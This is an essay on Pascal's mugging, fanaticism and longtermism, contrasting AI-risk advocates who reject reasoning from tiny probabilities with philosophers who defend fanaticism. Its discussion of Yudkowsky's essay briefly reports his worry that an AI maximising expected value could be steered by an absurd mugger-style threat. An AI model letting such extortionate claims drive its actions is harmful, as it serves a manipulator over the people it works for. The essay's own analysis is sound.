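# AI risk advocates' rejection of Pascalian reasoning and longtermist acceptance of fanaticism

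## Pascal's mugging, fanaticism and longtermism explained

Some prominent advocates of work on AI risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, say they would not act on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff and that their case never depended on one. Some philosophers whose research supports longtermism, a view that gives great weight to the distant future, argue that such chances can be worth taking, however small. The two groups often recommend the same work, so each seems to rely on reasons the other rejects.

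AI risk in this debate mostly means existential risk from artificial intelligence, which is the risk that it causes human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. How much the two positions conflict depends on which probability is claimed to be tiny, and on a few ideas from decision theory that both sides take for granted.

### Expected value and Pascal's wager

The expected value of an act is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate this with a coin bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Taking the bet has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5 dollars. Declining is worth 0, so someone who maximises expected value takes the bet. No single toss pays $4.50, but over many tosses the player's average winnings will come close to that figure,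 which is one reason the rule seems sensible in ordinary gambling. This reason doesn't apply to a bet that is offered only once and will almost certainly lose.

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, applied this kind of calculation to religion. He argued that people should bet on God because the believer risks something finite for a chance at an infinite reward. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the argument, infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, while the expected value of betting against God is finite. The argument therefore applies however unlikely the reader thinks God's existence is, as long as the probability is above zero.

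Critics have also attacked the wager's use of an infinite reward. Diderot remarked that an imam could reason in the same way, and if every rival god offers an infinite reward, expected value alone cannot rank them. Tossing a coin to decide whether to believe also has infinite expected value, since half of infinity is infinity. So does going out for a hamburger, if there is some chance that the diner ends up believing anyway. These objections depend on the reward being infinite.

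Hájek and Jackson explain why that conclusion is too hasty. Pascal's audience is finite, so there is a lowest positive probability that any of its members assigns to God's existence. If that probability is one in a trillion, a finite reward worth many trillions of times the stake is enough to persuade even the reader who assigns it.

### The mugging, with finite payoffs

Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, named the finite version. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is an exponent tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, and the number in the threat, with one more arrow, is larger still.

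Yudkowsky argues against the obvious reply that such an outlandish threat must be correspondingly improbable. He uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, as a principled way to assign probabilities. It bases a hypothesis's probability on the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and each extra bit halves that probability. Magic powers from outside the universe would take a long program, so their probability is minute. But a very short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so raising the number of victims to that level barely lowers the probability further. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a decimal point, then as many zeros as would fill the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying that fraction by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

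Opposite possibilities also don't cancel as neatly as rival infinite gods might. One commenter on the post objected that the stranger could just as well kill the people if paid. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance, and that with a payoff this large, even the smallest imbalance decides the matter. Hájek and Jackson mention that Hiller and Hansen later defended the cancelling reply by pairing every mugger with a possible mirror image who rewards refusal. This defence works only if the two probabilities match exactly, which is a demanding assumption.

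Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, presented it from the start as a defect in a rule of reasoning. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than give the mugger five dollars, but admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. He worried that an AI programmed to multiply probabilities by payoffs would lack the human instinct to laugh the mugger off, so an absurd threat could control its decisions.

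The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story as a comic dialogue that uses smaller numbers and makes the steps easier to follow. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley, realises that the gun is at home, and proposes a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will return a multiple of its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of an honest return at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal still declines, with good reason. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks the mugger is much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100. No offer will tempt him as long as the probability falls fast enough when the promised sum grows.

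The mugger then claims magical powers to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal gives a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Because this probability is the same for promises of every size, a large enough promise will always make the deal favorable. Pascal values the 10 livres at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal 100 expected happy days in exchange for one. Pascal has said that he sets no upper limit on value and has no aversion to risk, so he hands over the wallet. He mentions some doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that none are involved.

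The usual axioms of decision theory exclude infinite values, so a critic can reject Pascal's original wager without giving up anything else. But the axioms allow very large finite values like the mugger's payoff, and finite values don't all tie with one another. Anyone who thinks Pascal should keep his wallet must therefore deny a premise that looked harmless, such as his claim that more happy days are always proportionally better, or his assumption that the mugger is equally likely to keep a promise of any size. Otherwise, they must say that some probabilities are too small to count. Hájek and Jackson point out that any passer-by might, with some minuscule probability, repay a gift a quadrillion times over, so the same arithmetic could lead Pascal to give his wallet to strangers who never asked for it.

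### Fanaticism

Pascal's surrender reflects a general view that philosophers call fanaticism. On this view, for any sure good and any probability above zero, however small, there is a finite payoff large enough that a gamble on it at that probability is better than the sure good. The term is technical and doesn't imply zeal. The denial of fanaticism, called moderation, is the view that some probabilities are too small for any finite payoff to outweigh a sure good.

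Hájek and Jackson give the example of a donor who can either save 1,000 people from dying of malaria for certain or take a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving a billion people, perhaps through speculative research on how to prevent a catastrophe. The gamble saves 100,000 people in expectation, a hundred times as many as the sure option, but it fails 9,999 times in 10,000, and then the 1,000 people die and no one is saved. Someone can prefer the gamble at these odds without being a fanatic. A fanatic must also accept that, even at odds of one in a quadrillion or worse, some payoff would be large enough to justify letting the 1,000 people die.

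Maximising expected value leads to fanaticism if value has no upper limit. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) compares saving one life for certain with a tiny chance of creating perhaps trillions of blissful lives, and notes that maximising expected value favours the gamble, however small the chance, if the outcome is good enough. Most people find that hard to accept. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) calls fanaticism "extremely counterintuitive". Its defenders do not really deny this, but they state the view formally and use that statement to argue that every alternative is worse.

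Long odds alone don't explain the recoil, though. Hájek and Jackson borrow a case from Kaczmarek in which a warlord has a medicine that could save millions and will release it if you give him your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow there is extremely unlikely, yet paying the warlord seems much more reasonable than paying the mugger. One difference may be that we know what snow is and roughly how often it falls, while Pascal made up the probability of a visitor from another dimension on the spot. Whatever the explanation, a simple probability cut-off might not sort the two cases correctly.

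Fanaticism is also distinct from Pascalian reasoning, which justifies an act by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff. Fanaticism is a claim about which gambles are better than which sure things, and one can accept it while working on AI risk for reasons that involve no tiny probability. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also points out that a decision theory can require enormous sacrifices without being fanatical, as long as it doesn't require them for the sake of remote chances.

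### Longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists consider effects thousands or even millions of years away, whereas familiar appeals to think ahead look only decades or a century into the future (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025). Strong longtermism is the more ambitious claim that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021).

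Greaves and MacAskill's argument starts from the number of people who might one day live. In *Summary*, a digest of their paper, Thornley supposes a 0.1% probability that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion lives per century. That future would contain 100 quadrillion lives, so the expected number is 100 trillion. Once they allow for space settlement and digital minds, Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. With so many expected lives, a very small reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh nearly anything else. They cite an estimate that spending $1.2 billion on detecting large asteroids would lower the risk of extinction in the next hundred years by 1 in 300 billion, and calculate a return of about 300,000 expected future lives for each $100. The best charities working on present problems save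 about 0.025 lives for the same money.

This is plainly open to the charge of fanaticism, which Greaves and MacAskill treat as one of the most pressing objections to their view. They reply first that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences, so perhaps we should accept it. Their second reply is that the probabilities in their argument may not be small enough for the problem to arise. This is close to what the AI risk advocates say, and a longtermist who relies on it alone does not have to decide whether to accept fanaticism.

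### Three probabilities that the debate runs together

The case for AI risk work involves at least three probabilities, and people who say whether these are tiny often don't make clear which one they mean. The baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens if a given actor does nothing. The difference-making probability is the probability that a given person, grant or movement prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The third is the probability that the future would be vast if humanity avoided the catastrophe.

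Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor is thinking of giving $1 million to AI safety research.

| Probability | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 1 in 10 |
| Difference-making probability of the grant | 1 in 1 million (the risk falls from 10% to 9.9999%) |
| Probability of a vast future if humanity avoids the catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 |
| Probability that the grant secures a vast future | 1 in 1 billion |

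The baseline risk of catastrophe is as high as that of many things people insure against, but the chance that this grant prevents the catastrophe is 100,000 times smaller. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the grant saves 8,000 of them in expectation. At the rate Thornley reports for the best present-day charities, the same $1 million would almost certainly save about 250 people. So even without counting future generations, the donor must choose between a near-certain benefit and a very unlikely one. Counting a vast future of 100 quadrillion lives raises the expected benefit to 100 million lives, but nearly all of that benefit depends on a 1 in 1 billion chance.

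Much of the public argument is about the first line of the table. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that when its writer asked people who work in AI safety how likely they think human extinction is within a decade, they gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. None offered one in a sextillion and then appealed to the size of the future. The writer's own guess was about 1%. The post argues that neither 1% nor 10% is a Pascalian number, since people reason about such chances all the time. That seems right, and it answers the crudest form of the complaint, but it doesn't address the other lines of the table.

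A commenter on the post made part of this point, saying that critics who bring up Pascal usually have in mind the small probability that the future will contain septillions of people. The commenter added that a high risk of extinction strengthens the criticism by making that probability even smaller. That second claim is doubtful, because the value of preventing an AI catastrophe depends on how likely a vast future is once humanity has avoided the catastrophe. A high risk from AI makes a vast future less likely overall, but only other, later dangers would lower its likelihood after an AI catastrophe has been avoided.

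A version of Pascal's mugging also applies to the probability that one person's action makes a difference. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future, rather than magic, and on the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act will affect it. The EA Forum wiki entry *Pascal's mugging* resists extending the label to organised work on existential risk. It compares such work to voting in an election, where each person also has little chance of changing the result, and complains that people misapply the term to any case with high stakes, whatever the probability. Whether a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference is more like the voter's or the mugger's depends on the numbers as well as on principle.

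### Who "the movement" is

The people concerned belong to several overlapping groups, not a single movement that says one thing about tiny probabilities and believes another. One group is organisations that work on AI risk, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Another is funders with roots in effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The largest of these is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A third is academic philosophers, who speak for neither of the other groups and disagree among themselves. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, published both Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism and Barrett's defence of moderation in its working paper series. *Essays on Longtermism*, which Barrett edited with Greaves, includes work by both critics and supporters of longtermism.

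If Yudkowsky rejects Pascalian reasoning and Wilkinson defends fanaticism, they disagree with each other, but neither contradicts himself. A contradiction would require a person or organisation that rejects reasoning from tiny probabilities but also needs it to justify what they do. This is worth looking for because the groups overlap, and the same people sometimes write the philosophy, advise donors and make the public case.

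## AI risk advocates who refuse to act on tiny probabilities

Yudkowsky wrote the bluntest refusal to use Pascalian reasoning about AI. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (Yudkowsky, 2013) opens by claiming that anyone who plans a life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail. Near the end he writes, "I abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relied on public donations, and an argument for giving at any odds would have helped it raise money. But MIRI also had an interest in not sounding like the mugger in Pascal's mugging, who asks for money in exchange for a tiny chance of a huge payoff, so his statement carries less weight than his reasons for it.

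### Szilard, Fermi and the ten percent

Yudkowsky's main example comes from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that fission chain reactions might be possible, wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard and a fellow physicist, Isidor Rabi, went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent isn't remote if we may die of it, and that a patient with pneumonia who heard that figure from a doctor would get excited about it.

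Yudkowsky thinks the ten percent was itself the mistake, although the exchange looks like a success for multiplying a low probability by a large stake. Nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction, but nobody would have expected to by then even if chain reactions were possible, and he knows of no physical reason to think them unlikely. He suspects that Fermi picked a number that would let him drop the subject. A rule about multiplying wouldn't have helped, because Fermi was free to make up the number. He might have said one percent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply, and one in ten thousand if he had foreseen an answer to that.

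The essay's title refers to people who are half-rational: they have learned not to chase tiny probabilities but still accept bad arguments that a probability is tiny. One such argument lists every step that must go right and leaves out the alternative routes. Ten steps that are each 80% likely have a joint probability of only 11%, and a determined sceptic can always add an eleventh. Another dismisses a claim by putting the person who makes it into an unflattering category, such as people who believe the fate of the world depends on them. People who make these errors and then multiply by an enormous payoff may still act sensibly because the mistakes cancel, but if they give up only the multiplying, they will ignore real dangers. Yudkowsky therefore refuses to act on tiny probabilities only on the condition that people first take the evidence at face value, without lowering a probability because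 the conclusion sounds absurd.

Several readers disputed the history. One quoted a further passage from Rhodes, in which Fermi's young collaborator Herbert Anderson recalls that nothing then known guaranteed that fission would emit neutrons, so someone had to measure it. Others read Fermi's ten percent as an estimate about the neutrons alone. On these readings, ten percent may have been a fair guess by a careful experimenter, and the story supports Rabi's point more than Yudkowsky's. That makes it weaker evidence that sceptics invent low numbers to excuse inaction, but it still gives no support to acting on tiny probabilities, since nobody in it does so.

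### Where Yudkowsky draws the line

Readers also asked how large a probability has to be before this kind of objection stops applying. Yudkowsky replied that he is usually fine with dropping a one-time probability of 0.1% from his calculations. "One-time" matters because a 0.1% risk taken every day for three years will more likely than not happen at least once. He wrote that a 10% chance is much too high to drop from a major strategic decision, but that he would still be uncomfortable building his life around one. If an asteroid had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, and someone might be able to stop it but nobody was trying, he would go on working on Friendly AI, his term for advanced AI that reliably serves humanity's interests, while "screaming pretty loudly about the asteroid on the side".

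This is stricter than necessary to rule out Pascal's mugger, and it suggests that he sets a much higher standard for devoting a career to a danger than for paying attention to it.

Yudkowsky gave another figure in the comment thread *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* (Yudkowsky, 2013). A critic had accused MIRI's supporters of multiplying a 1 in 2,000 chance by seven billion lives, and had pointed to a recorded talk. Before watching it, Yudkowsky promised to disown the talk if it gave Friendly AI no better than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. He wrote that he doesn't take up long-term projects at odds like that, though he sometimes avoids doing things because of dangers that small. He didn't explain the difference. Perhaps the reason is that avoiding something usually takes less effort than a long project.

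The talk turned out to contain a different calculation:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds advanced AI | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills us | 80% |
| We manage to build the safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is the reason we manage | 30% |
| All four together | about 7% |

Yudkowsky disagreed with some of the inputs but accepted acting on the result. He wrote that people start internet companies on a 7% chance of a large payoff and are not being irrational. The critic then objected that, for a donor, the 30% has to be the probability that humanity survives if this organisation gets the money and dies if it doesn't, and that hardly any donor could be so confident. That is a fair objection to the 7%, at least as a donor's estimate. Yudkowsky's position is that a small contribution to a large effort always changes the probability of success by a small amount, and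 that this doesn't make the effort a Pascal's wager.

One participant in the discussion of the 2013 essay used a far looser standard, reserving the word "Pascalian" for probabilities close to the smallest that anyone can meaningfully assert. Suppose humanity were sure of a wonderful future as long as a certain person didn't win the lottery. Worrying about the lottery would not be Pascalian by this standard, even though the chance of winning a big one is typically one in many millions. Another reader took Yudkowsky to mean that 1% is an ordinary probability and 1 in 10,000 is effectively Pascalian. These standards differ by a factor of at least a thousand, perhaps because the first concerns which probabilities people can meaningfully assert and the second concerns which are worth devoting a career to.

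### Better odds elsewhere

Yudkowsky's first reason for refusing to act on tiny probabilities is that doing so is unnecessary. The 2013 essay lists several technologies that could plausibly decide humanity's future, including AI, advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. He argues that if one project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, there should be another with a better chance of an equally large effect. In the thread about the talk, he wrote that anyone who finds no existing effort with better odds than 1 in 2,000 should start one or give money to somebody who will. He expected such opportunities to exist because people alive shortly before AI transforms the world are very early in what could be a very long history, so they should find many chances to influence it, some of them reasonably good.

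The same argument came up again in April 2022, after MIRI announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy based on the premise that humanity would probably not survive advanced AI. Readers asked whether work on such a hopeless problem had become Pascalian by MIRI's own standards. One reply quoted Yudkowsky's disavowal and explained it as advice about choosing between projects. The commenter argued that someone who wants the universe as a whole to go well would be silly to focus on interventions with a one-in-a-million chance of vastly improving the future when others have a one-in-a-thousand chance, and doesn't need to work on supervolcanoes that might destroy humanity when engineered pandemics are much more likely to. But the commenter thought a 1 in 100 chance of survival, a figure they admitted to making up, would be far too high to justify giving up and spending the remaining years on sudoku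 and Netflix.

This reason for refusing long odds works only when better odds are available. It favors a one-in-a-thousand chance over a one-in-a-million chance, and a fanatic would agree, since a better chance of the same payoff is better on anyone's view. It doesn't help someone whose available projects are all one-in-a-million shots. The 2022 reply goes further in one place. Hard work would obviously not be worth doing, according to the reply, if it could raise the odds of survival only from 1 in 10 to the power of a googol to 5 in 10 to the power of a googol (a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). That is a real limit on Pascalian reasoning, but it rules out hardly anything that anyone would propose.

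One of the doubters in the same discussion proposed a more demanding rule. In altruistic decisions, this commenter would give less weight to outcomes so unlikely that we should expect anything as extreme less than once in human history. For AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, the threshold came to roughly 1 in 1,000. The commenter would withdraw the objection if the chance of success were above 1%. They also estimated the value of the work if future generations don't count. Spending $10 billion to cut the chance of ten billion deaths by 1 in 10,000 saves a million lives in expectation, at $10,000 each, which the commenter judged worse value than the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. A donor could therefore reject the project because of its cost per life saved, without any theory about small probabilities.

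### Arguments that evidence can't affect

The second reason is that Pascalian reasoning cuts off inquiry. If work on AI is worth doing however small the chance that it helps, nothing anyone learns about that chance can count against the work. Yudkowsky's critic in the 2013 thread called this trick a "Pascal Scam". Somebody announces a 50% probability that 10³⁰ people will die unless the audience hands over a lot of money. The audience doesn't believe the 50% but pays anyway, because with so many lives at stake a much lower probability would be enough. Yudkowsky objects to much the same move. He thinks it would be Pascal's wager to give a whole route to a good outcome a tiny probability and then use the size of the benefit to shut down discussion of whether the next bit of effort should go elsewhere.

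MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) responds to a Vox article by the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had presented AI safety as a bet on a very small chance of a terrible disaster. MIRI replied that it considers a catastrophe likely if nobody acts, and that serious work on alignment would make one substantially less likely. Evidence could overturn either claim, and MIRI said it would give AI alignment a lower priority if it came to think the risks very unlikely. It expected effective altruists who strongly disagreed about the future of AI to work on something else, and it didn't want donations made "just in case". The commitment would be firmer if MIRI had said what probability it meant by "very unlikely".

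Holden Karnofsky took a similar line from outside the field. He was then at GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, and he discussed MIRI in an edited email conversation, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014). He recalled MIRI supporters appealing to "even a chance" that it was right. He called this reasoning invalid and added that "even Eliezer says so". He thought people shouldn't donate based on sufficiently uncertain arguments, however big the numbers in them. He also wouldn't put a figure on the uncertainty. Saying 1 in 10 billion would claim a confidence he didn't have, and he didn't see why declining to say it should oblige him to donate. He said he would probably suggest a week of dentistry to a good dentist who knew nothing about Africa but wanted to spend a week doing whatever would help it most.

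This rule is about the quality of the evidence, so it could also exclude a made-up 10% chance. Some sceptics of AI risk seem to mean something like this when they call it Pascalian, in that they object to changing laws on the basis of subjective estimates with no track record. Telling them that 10% is not a small number doesn't answer this objection.

Yudkowsky worried that general doubt can also do great damage. He told Karnofsky that in 2009 he had suspected economists understood too little for their recovery plans to do any good. By 2014 he had concluded that if the White House and the Federal Reserve had shared his despair and done nothing, the United States would have been in another Great Depression. Karnofsky replied that he had never advised the Fed to do nothing. His rule depends on who is deciding and what they know, so a donor who spends two hours a year on the question may be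 right to ignore AI while a specialist is right to work on it.

### Why long shots disappoint

Yudkowsky's third reason is that plans built on long odds fail in practice. One reader joked that a person chasing a 1 in 10,000 chance is doomed 9,999 times out of 10,000. People who maximise expected value already know that such a gamble will almost certainly fail, but they think the payoff makes up for it. This reason counts against their view only if Yudkowsky means that the true odds are worse than the stated ones, or that people who live this way choose badly.

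He argues that anyone who takes evidence at face value will come across dozens of possibilities with a 0.01% chance of mattering enormously, and that a person who panics over each of them will have no time left when one with a large probability turns up. He also doubts that people can work well on something they truly consider a long shot. A physicist who believed that chain reactions had only a tiny chance of being important would invent a better refrigerator instead. One who keeps working on fission probably doesn't believe the probability they state.

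Ozy Brennan's essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds reasons to distrust the numbers. Brennan thinks people can cope with probabilities of 1 in 100, and with practice even 1 in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at 1 in a billion. At 1 in a sextillion (a 1 followed by 21 zeros), there are too many absurd possibilities to consider. Perhaps the main effect of your life will be to make a stranger late home from work, so that they conceive a different child, who becomes the wisest person in history. Perhaps human extinction would be good because blissfully happy crabs would evolve afterwards. Nobody knows whether these are more or less likely than 1 in a sextillion, so nobody can tell whether the expected value is positive or negative.

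Brennan also appeals to the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten projects are equally good but the estimates of their value contain random errors. The project that looks best will be the one with the most favorable error, and it will disappoint whoever picks it. The noisier the estimates, the greater the disappointment, and estimates for speculative projects are very noisy. Brennan adds that under fairly reasonable assumptions, always choosing the non-speculative option beats sometimes choosing the speculative one, however good the speculative one looks. A lot depends on those assumptions, because a donor who knows roughly how noisy the estimates are can mark them down to match, and the speculative project may still come out ahead. The curse is a good reason to distrust a high estimate of a project's value, but it doesn't show that the project's chance of success is too small to count.

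### What odds the advocates think they face

These reasons would also rule out work on AI if the odds involved were tiny, but the advocates think they are not. Brennan found that people in AI safety gave high odds of extinction, and contrasts them with people who work on sodium-ion batteries or malaria vaccines, who would be baffled to be asked whether their technology might kill everyone. The main reason for caution about these estimates, also from Brennan, is that people who conclude that AI is about to cause extinction tend to get jobs trying to prevent it, while people who conclude otherwise do something else. A guess of 50% then sounds restrained among colleagues who say 99%.

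High figures are common outside Brennan's informal sample too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Many people had just learned this from Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which had drawn over 110 million views. The figures may be wrong, but they are good evidence that these researchers don't think they are guarding against a remote possibility.

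Another reply to Matthews's article, *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), argues that uncertainty about AI is no reason to pick a minuscule probability of success such as 10⁻¹⁵, and that uncertain people should guess closer to 50%. The first claim is right, but the second is hasty, because the chance that several uncertain claims are all true is usually well below 50%, though far above 10⁻¹⁵. The reply also cites Rob Wiblin, who spoke at the effective altruism conference Matthews covered, for the view that the case for reducing existential risk doesn't need Pascal's mugging.

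Wiblin illustrated this in 2015 with numbers that someone in the field might believe. In his example, there is a 10% chance that people create a superintelligence within a hundred years, and a 30% chance that harder and earlier work can solve the safety problem. Five suitable researchers who spend their whole careers on it raise the odds of a solution by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying by the 10% gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or 0.006% per member. Wiblin thought this no more Pascalian than doing basic science or running an outsider's political campaign, and noted that the calculation includes no enormous payoff.

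But 0.006% is about 1 in 17,000, which is lower than the odds Yudkowsky said nobody should plan a life around. Wiblin and Yudkowsky can both be right only if Yudkowsky's limit applies to the whole effort to make AI safe, as he later said. In Wiblin's example, that effort has about a 3% chance of mattering.

However, one person who replied to Wiblin said they had heard many AI risk advocates argue in person from tiny probabilities and vast futures. Another participant described this argument as a fallback for responding to people who think the work will almost certainly fail, and would have preferred advocates to argue that the work can succeed.

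### Staying at one in a million

None of Yudkowsky, MIRI and Brennan says outright that they would refuse to work on a one-in-a-million risk. Yudkowsky comes closest, by turning down long-term projects with a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world, which is 500 times one in a million. But a project's chance of success could be low even if the danger is very probable.

Gregory Lewis, who also works on existential risk, takes nearly the opposite view. He regards a probability of 1 in 10 billion as reasonably Pascalian and 1 in 100 as definitely not, and suggests 1 in a million as a cautious threshold above which the concern no longer applies. Societies routinely act on chances this small. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators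 and plan for one before every take-off, and nobody considers this Pascalian. In an election with more than ten million voters, each may have less than a 1 in a million chance of deciding the result. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to destroy civilisation, although the chance of an impact is around 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century.

Lewis believes that the risks he works on are much more likely than a plane crash. He writes that he would still work on them even if they all turned out to be as improbable as an asteroid impact. He accepts that other causes might then be better value, but he objects to ruling the work out in advance because the probability is small.

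His examples also show how hard it is to apply a cut-off. By his rough figures, crossing a road once without looking has about an 8 in a million chance of causing serious injury, but doing it every day for sixty years has about a one in six chance. Someone who ignores small probabilities could therefore accept each crossing but reject the habit. Lewis suggests that a risk isn't Pascalian if at least one reasonable way of dividing it up gives a probability of one in a million or more.

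The aviation example is weaker than it looks. With millions of flights a year, a one-in-a-million risk per flight means several crashes a year, so safety engineers as a group can be almost certain they save lives. Nobody working to prevent extinction can rely on repetition in that way. Asteroid defence is a better comparison, because it guards against a single catastrophe that will probably not happen in our lifetimes, and most people seem glad someone is doing it.

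One reader argued instead that worrying about asteroids seems respectable because the probability of an impact comes from long observation and well-understood models. On this view, even a one-in-a-trillion chance can be worth acting on if the evidence for it is solid, and "Pascalian" should refer to numbers that could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis partly agreed and conceded that estimates of AI risk have less evidence behind them, but he would account for this within the calculation. In his view, someone who finds the whole idea outlandish can cut the estimate, by several orders of magnitude if necessary, and should then act on the reduced number.

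## Philosophers who accept fanaticism

Gregory Lewis sets the lowest probability worth acting on somewhere above one in 10 billion. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, sets no lower limit. His first reaction to extreme long shots is "Surely not", but he thinks every way of ruling them out has worse consequences.

### Dyson's Wager and the formal definition

Wilkinson's main example is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested that computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future, might keep running forever. A donor has $2,000. Giving it to a charity that distributes bed nets will certainly prevent one death from malaria. Giving it to research on positronium computers will almost certainly achieve nothing, because the universe probably has the wrong structure for them. But there is a tiny probability that the donation will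 lead to computers that support infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better option even if that probability is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and even if the bed nets would save a billion people.

The general claim compares two options:

- **Safe:** value v for certain.
- **Risky:** value V with probability ε, and value 0 otherwise.

Fanaticism holds that for every probability ε above 0 and every finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. The required V depends on ε and v, so a fanatic can still reject many unlikely gambles. If the prize stays the same, a low enough probability makes the gamble a bad one. For someone who maximises expected value, V must be larger than v divided by ε, so at odds of one in a million a gamble must save more than a million lives to beat saving one for certain. A fanatic could demand a far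 larger payoff, as long as some finite payoff would be enough.

Dyson's Wager involves an infinite payoff, but the argument doesn't depend on the payoff being infinite. If some finite number of lives is enough to justify the gamble at the given odds, an infinite number only makes the gamble better.

Wilkinson answers the objection that fanaticism is absurd by pointing out that people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false positive as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These findings show that people ignore chances they should take seriously. They are weaker evidence about odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, because someone can take a 1% chance seriously and still believe that some chances are too small to matter.

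Wilkinson also answers the objection that nobody lives long enough for such gambles to average out. He argues that how well the world goes depends on the separate decisions of countless people, and if they all maximise expected value, even very unlikely gambles will sometimes succeed. This is a reasonable defence of taking one-in-a-million chances, but at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ it would require far more decision-makers than humanity will ever have. Wilkinson, however, thinks the universe plausibly contains infinitely many.

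### From certainty to one in a million

People usually defend fanatical choices because expected value theory requires them. Wilkinson wants arguments that would also persuade someone who rejects that theory. The simplest, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, leads to fanaticism in small steps.

A 99% chance of saving ten lives seems better than saving one life for certain, and if ten isn't enough, a thousand or a billion surely would be. Suppose the same is true at every lower probability, so that a large enough rise in the payoff always makes up for cutting the probability of success by 1% of its current level. If a tenfold rise is enough each time, the sequence runs as follows.

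| Number of cuts | Probability of success | Lives saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 2 | 98.01% | 100 |
| 69 | about 50% | 10⁶⁹ |
| 459 | just under 1% | 10⁴⁵⁹ |
| 1,375 | just under 1 in 1 million | 10¹³⁷⁵ |

Each gamble is better than the one before it. Transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Applying it 1,375 times implies that the one-in-a-million gamble is better than saving a life for certain. Another 1,375 cuts bring the odds to about one in a trillion, and the sequence can continue to any probability above zero.

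Someone who maximises expected value would accept each cut in probability in return for just over 1% more lives, and would need only a little more than a million lives at the end. The argument also works for much more cautious people, who can ask for a trillionfold increase at every step, provided there is some increase they would accept. Wilkinson's own version uses smaller steps, each cutting the probability by one part in a million, so it takes about 13.8 million steps to reach a probability of one in a million.

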